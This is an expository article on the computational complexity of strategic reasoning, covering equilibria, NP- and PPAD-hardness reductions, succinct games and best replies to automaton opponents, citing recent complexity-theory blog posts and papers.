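# The computational complexity of strategic reasoning between agents that model each other

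## Games, bounded agents and the measures of computational difficulty

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several decision-makers do. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory are needed to solve a problem, whatever the method. The two fields meet because an agent that wants to choose well against another agent usually has to predict it, and prediction takes computation. The other agent is often trying to predict the first agent too. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have worked out how much computation many of these tasks need, and the amounts range from very little to more than any computer could supply.

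### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on the strategies they all choose. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives a common version of the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
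|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best reply to either move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

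That equilibrium is pure, meaning that neither player randomises. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, because for any pair of moves, at least one player would do better to switch. Roughgarden (2017) uses the game in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* to introduce mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over moves. A player who picks each move with probability one third is equally likely to win, lose or draw, whatever the opponent does. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, as Halpern (2008) recounts in *Computer Science and Game Theory*.

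Played once, the Prisoner's Dilemma requires no prediction, since defection is best whatever the other player does. When the game is repeated, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Suppose that two players meet for five rounds and add up their payoffs. Constant defection earns 25 against an opponent that always cooperates, but only 9 against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate four times and defect in the last round, which earns 17. There are many possible opponents, because a strategy for n rounds fixes a move after every possible history. Halpern counts $2^n - 1$ histories and so $2^{2^n-1}$ strategies, which is about two billion for five rounds and more than $10^{307}$ for ten.

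### How one agent can model another

A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited computing time, memory or program size. In *Computing Equilibria*, Roughgarden (2009) argues that when all the players are bounded, an equilibrium is a credible prediction of what they will do only if somebody can compute it with reasonable effort. He traces this argument back at least to the computer scientist Michael Rabin.

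One agent models another when it uses a representation of the other to work out what it will do. Suppose player A in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the full source code of its opponent, a computer program B. In principle, the code and its input determine what B will do, but A still has to work out the answer, and even a short program can run for a very long time. The direct method is to simulate B by running its code on that input and reading the output. This takes roughly as long as B itself takes to run. If B is also simulating A, each simulation contains another, and both may run forever.

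A could instead look for a proof, a chain of formal deductions from the text of B's program to a conclusion such as "B cooperates if A does". One proof can cover infinitely many situations and can be far shorter than a run of the program. However, a short proof may not exist, and A may not find it even if it does. If A has no program to inspect, it has to rely on beliefs, meaning probabilities over what B will do. B's move may depend on what B expects from A, so A needs nested beliefs, that is, beliefs about B's beliefs, which may in turn be about A's.

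Modelling can also change the incentives. Suppose that B always predicts A's move correctly and cooperates exactly when it predicts that A will cooperate. A then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the argument for defection no longer applies. This raises the computational questions of whether such a B can exist and how much computing it would need.

### Easy and hard problems

Roughgarden opens with two tasks that look alike. In the first, 1,000 medical graduates and 1,000 hospitals have ranked each other and must be given a stable matching, one in which no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In the second, a manager must pick a committee of fifteen from a staff of 150, many of whom do not get along, so that no two members are incompatible. Both tasks have far too many candidate answers to try one by one. A method by David Gale and Lloyd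 Shapley avoids this search in the first task, finding a stable matching in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of graduates. Nobody knows of a general method for the committee task that is much better than trying the combinations.

The usual dividing line is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that, on every input of length n, it stops within $cn^k$ steps. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. The line is crude, since $n^{100}$ counts as polynomial, but it reflects how much faster hardware helps. In the same running time, a computer twice as fast can handle inputs only one unit longer if the method needs $2^n$ steps, but about 40% longer if it needs $n^2$.

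### One formula and the questions it raises

The standard example of a hard problem is SAT: given a logical formula, decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A small instance is

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Each bracket is a clause, and all the clauses must hold. Of the eight possible assignments, two work: x and z true with y false, or y true with x and z false. The decision problem is whether any assignment makes the formula true, and here the answer is yes. The search problem is to find such an assignment, and the counting problem is to find how many there are, here two. For SAT, a fast method for the decision problem also gives a fast way to search. One can set x to true, test whether the rest of the formula can still hold, switch x to false if it cannot, and repeat this for each remaining variable.

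NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which may be hard to find but can be checked in one pass through the formula. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment is in co-NP, because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Adding the clauses (not x or y) and (x or not y) to the example forces x and y to take the same value, and then no assignment satisfies the formula. One can confirm this by checking all eight assignments to the three variables, but a formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ assignments, and no known form of certificate for unsatisfiability is always short.

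Problems in NP thus have the form "there is", and problems in co-NP have the form "for all". The polynomial hierarchy adds further levels above these two classes. Its second level allows "there is a choice such that for all choices" or the reverse order, and each further level allows one more alternation. An opponent introduces this alternation. Suppose one player sets x in the original three clauses, an opponent then sets y, and the first player sets z and wins if the formula is true. The first player loses even though the formula is satisfiable. If x is true, the opponent makes y true, and z would have to be both true and false. If x is false, the opponent makes y false, and the first clause fails.

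When the number of turns may grow with the formula, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Polynomial memory is enough, even if polynomial time is not, because a computer can explore the game one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for each. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The best-known is deciding whether a given program ever stops.

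The class #P consists of the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls Seinosuke Toda's theorem that the entire polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P. A fast method of counting would therefore answer questions with any fixed number of alternations.

### What a reduction shows

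A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. To translate the example formula into the committee problem, each entry in each clause becomes an employee labeled with that entry. This gives six employees: x and y from the first clause, "not x" and z from the second, and "not y" and "not z" from the third. Two employees get along if they come from different clauses and their labels do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" would. A harmonious committee of three must therefore have one member from each clause, and its members' labels describe an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. The only two such committees, {x, z, not y} and {y, not x, not z}, match the formula's two satisfying assignments.

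The translation is also quick for large formulas. A fast algorithm for picking committees would therefore give a fast algorithm for SAT, so picking committees is at least as hard as SAT. A translation in the other direction, from the committee problem into SAT, would show only that picking committees is no harder than SAT.

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and one that is also in NP, as SAT is, is NP-complete. The reduction above shows that the committee problem is NP-hard too. (Formulas with two entries per clause, like the example, are easy to decide, and the difficulty begins with three, in the version known as 3-SAT.) Either all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms or none does, and Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), puts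 the number of problems that reductions have linked in this way in the tens of thousands.

### The same questions about games

To check whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table, one computes what each player would earn from each alternative move. The pair is an equilibrium if no alternative earns either player more. Randomised alternatives need no separate test, because a mixture never earns more than the best move in it. The check takes polynomial time, so "is there an equilibrium in which both players get at least 3?" has the form of an NP question, with the equilibrium as the certificate. "Does every equilibrium leave some player with less than 3?" has the form of a co-NP question, because a single counterexample refutes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. For payoff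 tables in general, deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given amount is NP-complete, a result that Halpern credits to Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel. These classifications depend on quick checking, which is less straightforward with more players, because some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no certificate can list as exact fractions.

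Finding an equilibrium with no further conditions on it is a different kind of problem, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. Halpern notes that if this search problem were NP-complete, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers think is false. If SAT reduced to finding an equilibrium, every formula would translate into a game, and any equilibrium of that game would show whether the formula was satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium of its game would therefore be a short certificate of unsatisfiability.

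The class that fits is PPAD. Its model problem uses a huge network of one-way lines, in which a small program computes the points, if any, that come just before and after any given point. Given one point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because a line with a starting point cannot form a loop and so must end somewhere in a finite network. But following the line to its end can take exponentially many steps. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, but that they are easier than NP-complete problems.

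How hard a question is also depends on how the game is written down. A game with thirty players and two moves each has a full payoff table of about 32 billion numbers, one for each player under every combination of moves, but the rule that generates them may fit on one line. A succinct game is a game given by such a rule, or by a circuit that computes the payoffs. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so an algorithm that reads the whole table counts as fast if the input is the table, and as exponentially slow if the input is the rule. The rules of the five-round Prisoner's Dilemma likewise take only a few sentences, though its table would have two billion rows and as many columns.

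Describing a game succinctly can also move a question up the hierarchy. If a circuit computes the payoffs and each player has exponentially many moves, there are too many alternatives to check an equilibrium by trying each one. A pure equilibrium exists if there is a combination of moves such that, for all alternatives, no player gains by switching. This condition has the "there exists, for all" form of the second level.

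| Class | A question about games with that form |
|---|---|
| P | Is this pair of strategies an equilibrium of the game in this table? |
| NP | Does the game in this table have an equilibrium that pays both players at least 3? |
| co-NP | Does every equilibrium of the game in this table leave some player with less than 3? |
| Second level of the hierarchy | Does this succinct game have a pure equilibrium? |
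| PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in this game of many alternating moves? |
| #P | For how many sequences of coin flips does this randomising program cooperate? |
| PPAD | What is one mixed equilibrium of the two-player game in this table? |

### Worst cases and the assumption that P differs from NP

A polynomial-time algorithm must be fast on every input, so a proof of hardness rules out only an algorithm that is both fast and correct on all instances. An NP-complete question about games may still be easy for most games, or for the ones people care about. Hardness also concerns how running time grows with input size, so it implies nothing about a single small game.

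Most of these results are conditional as well. An NP-complete problem lacks a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP. If the two were equal, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, and the problems in PPAD would become easy too. PSPACE might still be larger than P, and undecidable problems would remain undecidable.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. On 3 December, Computational Complexity published Fortnow's view that it is now the biggest open problem in mathematics, since the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Fortnow believes that P differs from NP and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, agrees that they differ but is more hopeful about a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT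 HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. In November 2026, AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI had settled the algebraic analogue of the question by showing that the classes VP and VNP differ, but this does not decide P versus NP itself.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two reasons to believe, without a proof, that P differs from NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. The second is that such an algorithm would put every problem in NP into P, as Cook and Levin proved. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling, and the events of October 2026 support his view. That month, AI systems refuted three widely believed conjectures about how slow the best algorithms for certain problems must be. People had tried and failed for years to refute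 all three, but none had the support of a theorem like Cook and Levin's.

One of the three was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow describes an algorithm from OpenAI whose running time has the main factor $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate algorithm that also beats the conjectured bound and counts the satisfying assignments. Both running times are still far above any polynomial, so theorems that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected. More precise estimates of how many steps a problem needs often rested on the hypothesis. They may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need a different assumption. Gasarch suggests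 the weaker conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about $2^{n^c}$ steps.

The new algorithms don't help anyone solve actual formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a size no computer could store. Most working SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which has no good worst-case guarantee. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat clause learning.

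## Finding an equilibrium of a known game

When every player knows all the payoffs and expects the others to reply well to the strategies they face, a player can predict its opponents without seeing their source code. It does this by working out which strategies are best replies to each other. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, that is the natural prediction. If it has several, the player also needs to know which one the others expect, and may want to know whether any equilibrium is good for everyone.

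Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, asked how hard it is to answer questions about a game's equilibria. When an equilibrium describes the steady state of a biological system, nobody has to compute it. But economists often treat an equilibrium as an agreement that rational players negotiate or take from a mediator or a "game theory guide". Then a person or machine with limited computing power has to find it.

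### Good equilibria and unique equilibria

Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game, given as a payoff table, has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least r. They also proved that deciding whether such a game has only one Nash equilibrium is co-NP-complete. Both questions are at least as hard with more players.

The proof turns the committee problem, with n employees and a committee of k, into a two-player game. Each player either nominates an employee or challenges one. If both nominate, each earns 1 + 1/(nk) when they name the same employee, 1 when they name two employees who get along, and 0 when they name two who do not. A player who challenges the employee that the opponent nominates earns k, and the opponent loses $nk^2$. Any other challenge leaves both with 0.

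If a harmonious committee exists, both players can nominate its members with probability 1/k each. Their nominations coincide with probability 1/k, so each player earns $1 + 1/(nk^2)$ on average. A challenge would succeed with probability 1/k and earn only 1 on average. The threat of a challenge also keeps the players from limiting their nominations to fewer than k employees, because some employee would then be nominated often enough to make a challenge profitable. Gilboa and Zemel show that an equilibrium paying both players $1 + 1/(nk^2)$ exists only if there is a harmonious committee.

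### Correlated equilibrium

Both questions become easy for correlated equilibrium, a different solution concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of moves from a probability distribution that all the players know, and tells each player only its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is a best reply for every player, given what the player can infer from it about the others' recommendations and assuming that the others follow theirs.

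The game of chicken is a useful example. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, use these payoffs:

| | Other player swerves | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| Dare | 1, −5 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one player dares and the other swerves. It also has a mixed one, in which each player swerves with probability 5/6 and earns about −0.83 on average. A mediator can do better for both players than the mixed equilibrium. Suppose it tells both to swerve with probability 5/7, the first to dare and the second to swerve with probability 1/7, and the reverse with probability 1/7. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring earns 1 and swerving earns 0. A player told to swerve infers that the other was told the same with probability 5/6, which makes swerving and daring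 equally good. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each earns about −0.57 on average, more than in the mixed equilibrium because they never both dare.

If a is the probability that both players hear "swerve", and b is the probability of each of the other two recommendations, the condition for obeying "swerve" is a ≤ 5b. All the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are likewise linear inequalities in the probabilities of the combinations. Finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities and maximise a linear quantity is called linear programming, and it has polynomial-time algorithms. Requiring that every player earn at least r only adds one inequality per player. Uniqueness can be tested by computing the largest and smallest possible probability of each combination and checking that they are equal. This method fails for Nash equilibria because the players randomise independently, so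 the probability of a combination is a product of unknowns and the conditions are no longer linear.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but the players need a mediator or some other shared signal. However, Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a correlated equilibrium in which each player uses at most k different moves.

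### A formula turned into a game

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, found a reduction from SAT that settles the payoff question and the uniqueness question together. They strengthened it in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, where they work through a formula with two variables:

(x or not y) and (not x or y).

The formula is true exactly when x and y have the same value. The game built from it has two players with the same nine moves. Four moves assign a value to a variable: "x true", "x false", "y true" and "y false". Four more are checks, one for each variable and one for each clause. The last is a default move. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's follow by symmetry. The number ε is positive and can be arbitrarily small.

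| Row player's move | x true | x false | y true | y false | Any check | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| x false | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| y true | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| y false | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Check x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Check y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Check (x or not y) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Check (not x or y) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
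| Default | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ε |

If both players choose the default, each earns ε and would earn 0 by switching. This equilibrium exists whatever the formula.

Suppose the opponent plays "x true" and "y true" with probability one half each, which corresponds to the assignment with both variables true. Playing either move in response earns 1. Each of the four checks earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1. The default earns 1, and "x false" and "y false" earn −1/2. No move earns more than 1, so both players randomising this way is an equilibrium. By the same calculation, the assignment with both variables false gives another equilibrium.

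An assignment that violates the formula fails the test. If one player mixes "x true" and "y false", the other can earn 2 every time by playing "check (not x or y)", because neither value satisfies that clause. The other player would therefore switch to the check, so this is not an equilibrium.

It remains to rule out everything else:

- Suppose first that nobody uses the default. Each player could get 1 by switching to it, so each must already earn at least 1. No cell of the table gives the two players more than 2 in total, and any cell with a check or a contradiction between them gives less. The players must therefore name only values, and never contradict each other.
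- If a player named values of x less than half the time, "check x" would earn the opponent more than 1. The same goes for y. Each variable therefore gets probability exactly one half, and since the players agree, they use one value for each variable. Together those values form an assignment, and the clause checks eliminate every assignment that makes a clause false.
- If the opponent sometimes uses the default, the default beats every move that names a value. It earns at least as much against values and strictly more against the default. The only equilibrium with any use of the default is the one in which both players always choose it.

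The game thus has exactly three equilibria, two for the satisfying assignments and one default. Adding the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. It also adds two checks to the game. One earns 2 against the pair "x true" and "y true", and the other earns 2 against the pair "x false" and "y false", so only the default equilibrium remains.

With n variables, the construction gives each player a payoff of n − 1 in any equilibrium that comes from a satisfying assignment, and the payoff table grows only polynomially with the formula. An equilibrium better than the default exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. The default is the only equilibrium if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding whether it is the only one is co-NP-hard. For two players, a list of the moves that each player uses with positive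 probability is a short certificate for an equilibrium, because linear programming can find the probabilities from it.

The same game shows that other questions about an opponent are also hard. The move "x true" appears in some equilibrium exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment with x true, so deciding whether a rational opponent could make a given move in some equilibrium is NP-complete. The number of equilibria is the number of satisfying assignments plus one, so counting them is #P-hard.

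Finding an equilibrium whose total payoff is merely close to the best is still hard. Because ε can be tiny, an algorithm that always found an equilibrium with even a thousandth of the best possible total payoff could distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Gilboa and Zemel's construction does not give this result, because once its payoffs are shifted to be nonnegative, as any meaningful ratio requires, its good and bad equilibria have almost the same payoffs.

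### Finding any equilibrium at all

None of this shows that finding a single equilibrium is hard. In the game above, the default equilibrium is easy to spot. Nimrod Megiddo gave the earlier argument in 1988, showing that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is not NP-complete unless NP equals co-NP. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that NP-completeness proofs rely heavily on the possibility that no solution exists, which Nash's theorem rules out.

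Christos Papadimitriou classified search problems by the argument that guarantees they have a solution. For the class PPAD, the argument is that a line with a start must also have an end. For a related class, PLS, it is that a path that always goes uphill in a finite landscape must reach a peak.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD because of how Nash proved that equilibria exist. His proof uses a continuous function that shifts each player's probabilities towards moves that would earn more. An equilibrium is a point that this function leaves in place, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists because the function maps the region of possible probabilities to itself. In two dimensions, one can look for a fixed point by dividing the region into small triangles and colouring each corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the function moves it.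 A triangle with all three colours marks an approximate fixed point, because its corners are close together but the function moves them in conflicting directions.

One can find such a triangle by walking from the boundary through edges that have one red end and one blue end, called doors. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one door, and any other triangle has two or none. The walk enters through a boundary door and leaves each triangle by its other door, so there is never a choice of direction. It ends in a three-coloured triangle or back at the boundary. The colouring rules make the number of boundary doors odd, so at least one walk must end inside. But the walk may be long, because the number of triangles grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision.

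This shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than the problems in PPAD. Showing that it is at least as hard requires turning any given line-following problem into a game whose equilibria solve it, so the equilibrium probabilities must carry out a computation. One step of such a computation is copying a number, which three players can do if the number is the probability that player X is "on". Player W goes left or right, earning 1 on the left if X is on and 1 on the right if player V is on. V earns 1 for being on when W goes left, and 1 for being off when W goes right. If V were on less often than X, W would always go left, and V would then do best to always be on, which is a contradiction. If V were on more often than X, W would always go right, and V would do best to always be off, which is also a contradiction. In equilibrium, V is therefore on exactly as often as X.

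Small changes to W's payoffs make V's probability a sum or a fraction of other players' probabilities. Networks of such players can simulate a circuit step by step, and when the circuit's output feeds back into its input, an equilibrium must be a fixed point. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first encoded fixed points in a game with many players, each affected by only a few others, and then reduced it to a game with four players. Two independent proofs soon lowered the number to three.

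*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players, a result Chen and Deng had found the year before. There had been reasons to expect a fast algorithm for two players. A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, but a three-player game may not. A key step of the earlier proofs also did not carry over to two players. Chen and colleagues avoided that step by encoding the variables directly in the probabilities of the players' mixed strategies. They also proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete if each player may fall short of a best reply by an amount that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, though coarser approximations are easier to find.

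For games with three or more players, finding an equilibrium to within a tiny error is PPAD-complete. Roughgarden reports a result by Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis that finding an exact equilibrium of such a game appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD.

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) informally calls the two-player search problem "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that an equilibrium always exists. The evidence that it has no fast algorithm is weaker than for SAT, because every problem in PPAD could be easy even if P differs from NP. Researchers have failed for decades to find fast algorithms for problems in the class, such as finding fixed points. Roughgarden gives two firmer reasons to think PPAD is hard. An algorithm that can only query the line-following program at individual points, without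 reading its code, provably needs exponentially many queries. Sufficiently strong but unproved cryptographic assumptions also imply that PPAD is hard.

The results also concern worst cases. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a path-following method from the 1960s, takes exponential time on some two-player games. Newer algorithms guess which moves the players use, then find the probabilities of those moves by linear programming. They need exponentially many guesses on some games, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that they are often quite fast in practice.

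### Games given by a rule

So far the input has been a full payoff table. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2009) studies succinct games in which circuits compute the payoffs. In these games, even checking an equilibrium can be hard.

The number of alternatives can make it hard to check whether a strategy is a best reply. Consider a game in which a single player chooses between a payoff of 0 and the output of a circuit whose input the player also chooses. Taking the 0 is a best reply only if the circuit outputs 0 on every input. Checking this is co-NP-complete, and the same holds for games with two players.

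The other reason is the number of opponents. Suppose there are many players with two moves each. Player 1 can take a payoff of 1/2 or the output of a circuit that reads all the other players' moves. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so in equilibrium each of them flips a fair coin. To know whether choosing the circuit's output is a best reply, player 1 must know whether the circuit outputs 1 on at least half of its inputs. This is a counting problem, and Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that checking an equilibrium of such a game is as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with a #P oracle. With many players and many moves, the two difficulties combine.

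Questions about good or unique equilibria become harder still in Boolean games, where each player sets some true-or-false variables and wants its own formula to come out true. The formula may depend on variables that other players control. Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, showed that for two players, deciding whether some mixed equilibrium meets a given payoff guarantee is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with certificates of exponential length. A player with k variables has $2^k$ pure strategies, so a mixed strategy can consist of exponentially many probabilities. Ianovski uses these probabilities to record an exponentially long computation, and sets the payoffs so that the players are in equilibrium only if the record is correct.

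| Question about a two-player game | Payoffs in a table | Payoffs from a circuit or formula |
|---|---|---|
| Is this pair of strategies an equilibrium? | P | co-NP-complete |
| Does some equilibrium give each player at least r? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Is there only one equilibrium? | co-NP-complete | coNEXP-complete |
| If one player's gain is the other's loss, can the first secure more than r on average? | P | EXP-complete |

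EXP, in the last row, is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It is known to be larger than P, so the EXP- and NEXP-complete questions have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

Private information has a similar effect. Suppose each player has a type that only it knows, such as the strength of its hand in a card game. A pure strategy assigns a move to every type, so a player with ten moves and twenty types has $10^{20}$ pure strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players and equally likely types. When the game moves between states over time, the question is PSPACE-hard, even if the players never observe anything that happened earlier.

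### Settling for less than a best reply

A condition weaker than equilibrium might be easier to satisfy. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) study one that is about as weak as possible. They ask whether a game has a combination of pure moves in which no player plays a worst response, meaning a move that earns the player strictly less than every other move would, given what the others do. Their games have many players, a fixed number m of moves per player, and payoffs computed by circuits.

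Deciding whether all players can simultaneously avoid their worst move, given what the others play, is NP-complete for every number of moves m ≥ 2, as is deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists. With two moves the questions coincide, since avoiding the worse move means choosing the better one. For larger m, Ahunbay and colleagues reduce from the problem of whether any input makes a circuit output 1, which is equivalent to SAT. They replace each input with a group of m players, who choose numbers from 0 to m − 1. If each group's members all choose 0 or all choose 1, and the circuit outputs 1 on those values, every player gets a bonus of m + 1. In addition, player ℓ of a group always receives the remainder when ℓ plus the sum of the group's numbers is divided by m.

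If the three players in a group choose 2, 0 and 1, the sum is 3, and they receive the remainders of 4, 5 and 6 on division by 3, which are 1, 2 and 0. The third player would get 2 by switching to 0 and 1 by switching to 2, so its current move is its worst response. Whenever there is no bonus, every group has a player in this position, because the m players receive the payoffs from 0 to m − 1 in some order and the one with 0 would gain from any change. When there is a bonus, any single change removes it, so every player is already playing a best response. A combination without worst responses therefore exists exactly when the circuit can output 1. Counting these combinations is #P-complete because they correspond one to one to the inputs on which the circuit outputs 1.

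In these games, a player who knows the others' moves can easily find its best response by evaluating its payoff circuit m times. Finding moves that suit every player at once is hard, even in potential games, where one function of all the moves rises by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player switches to a better move. At any peak of this function, no player is making its worst response, so a combination without worst responses always exists. Finding one is nevertheless PLS-complete, as is finding a pure equilibrium.

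Requiring only that nobody plays a worst response makes the problem easier when each player interacts with few others and has many moves. If each player has at least m moves and picks one uniformly at random, its chance of playing the worst response is at most 1/m. Suppose that each player's payoff depends on at most d other players, that this dependence is mutual, and that m is at least $e(d^2+1)$, where e is about 2.718. A standard result in probability then guarantees a combination of moves in which nobody plays a worst response, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-complete for games of this kind with 28 or more moves per player.

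Ahunbay and colleagues also relaxed the requirement that every player play well. They look for a combination of moves in which at least a fraction α of the players choose from the top fraction β of their options, given what the others do. This is tractable if α is at most β. A player who picks at random lands in the top fraction β with probability at least β, so on average at least a fraction β of the players succeed. Drawing n + 1 random combinations for n players and checking each one finds a suitable combination with probability above one half. The problem is NP-hard if α is greater than β.

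With ten moves per player, it is thus easy to find a combination in which 90% of the players avoid their worst response, and NP-hard to find one in which all of them do. For best responses, the limit is 10% of the players. The groups described above explain these limits. If the circuit never outputs 1, then for every number q up to m, exactly q of the m players in each group are playing one of their q best moves, whatever moves the players choose, so no combination can do better than random choice does on average.

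## Computing the best reply to a known program

A player who knows an opponent's exact strategy only has to find the moves that earn the most against it, without guessing which equilibrium the opponent expects. In a single game, the player compares its own moves. In a repeated game, each move can also change what the opponent does later, so the player must choose a whole sequence of moves. With two moves per round, there are $2^n$ sequences for n rounds. How hard it is to find the best one depends on what kind of program the opponent runs.

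### Opponents that are finite automata

A finite automaton is a simple program with a fixed number of states. It plays a fixed move in each state and changes state according to the other player's last move. Tit for tat is an automaton with one state for cooperating and one for defecting. Game theorists began using automata in the 1980s to model bounded players, partly because limits on the automata's size can sustain cooperation.

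Suppose that the game goes on forever and the replier wants the highest average payoff per round. The first few rounds do not affect this average, so the replier only needs to steer the automaton into the best cycle of states and keep it there. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, notes that it is enough to consider cycles that pass through each state at most once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit for tat has three:

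| Replier | Tit for tat | Replier's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 3 |
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Alternates between cooperating and defecting | 2.5 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 1 |

Constant cooperation is therefore a best reply. A larger automaton can have exponentially many such cycles, but standard graph algorithms find the one with the highest average payoff in polynomial time without listing them all.

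Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that finding a best reply to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is hard otherwise. Several automata together act like one large automaton, whose states are the combinations of their states. Three ten-state opponents have 1,000 combinations, but twenty have $10^{20}$.

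The problem is also hard with one opponent if the replier does not know which automaton that opponent is using. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, studied an opponent that picks an automaton at random before the game starts, with probabilities the replier knows. Ben-Porath showed that it is hard to find a best reply, and also hard to check whether a given automaton is one.

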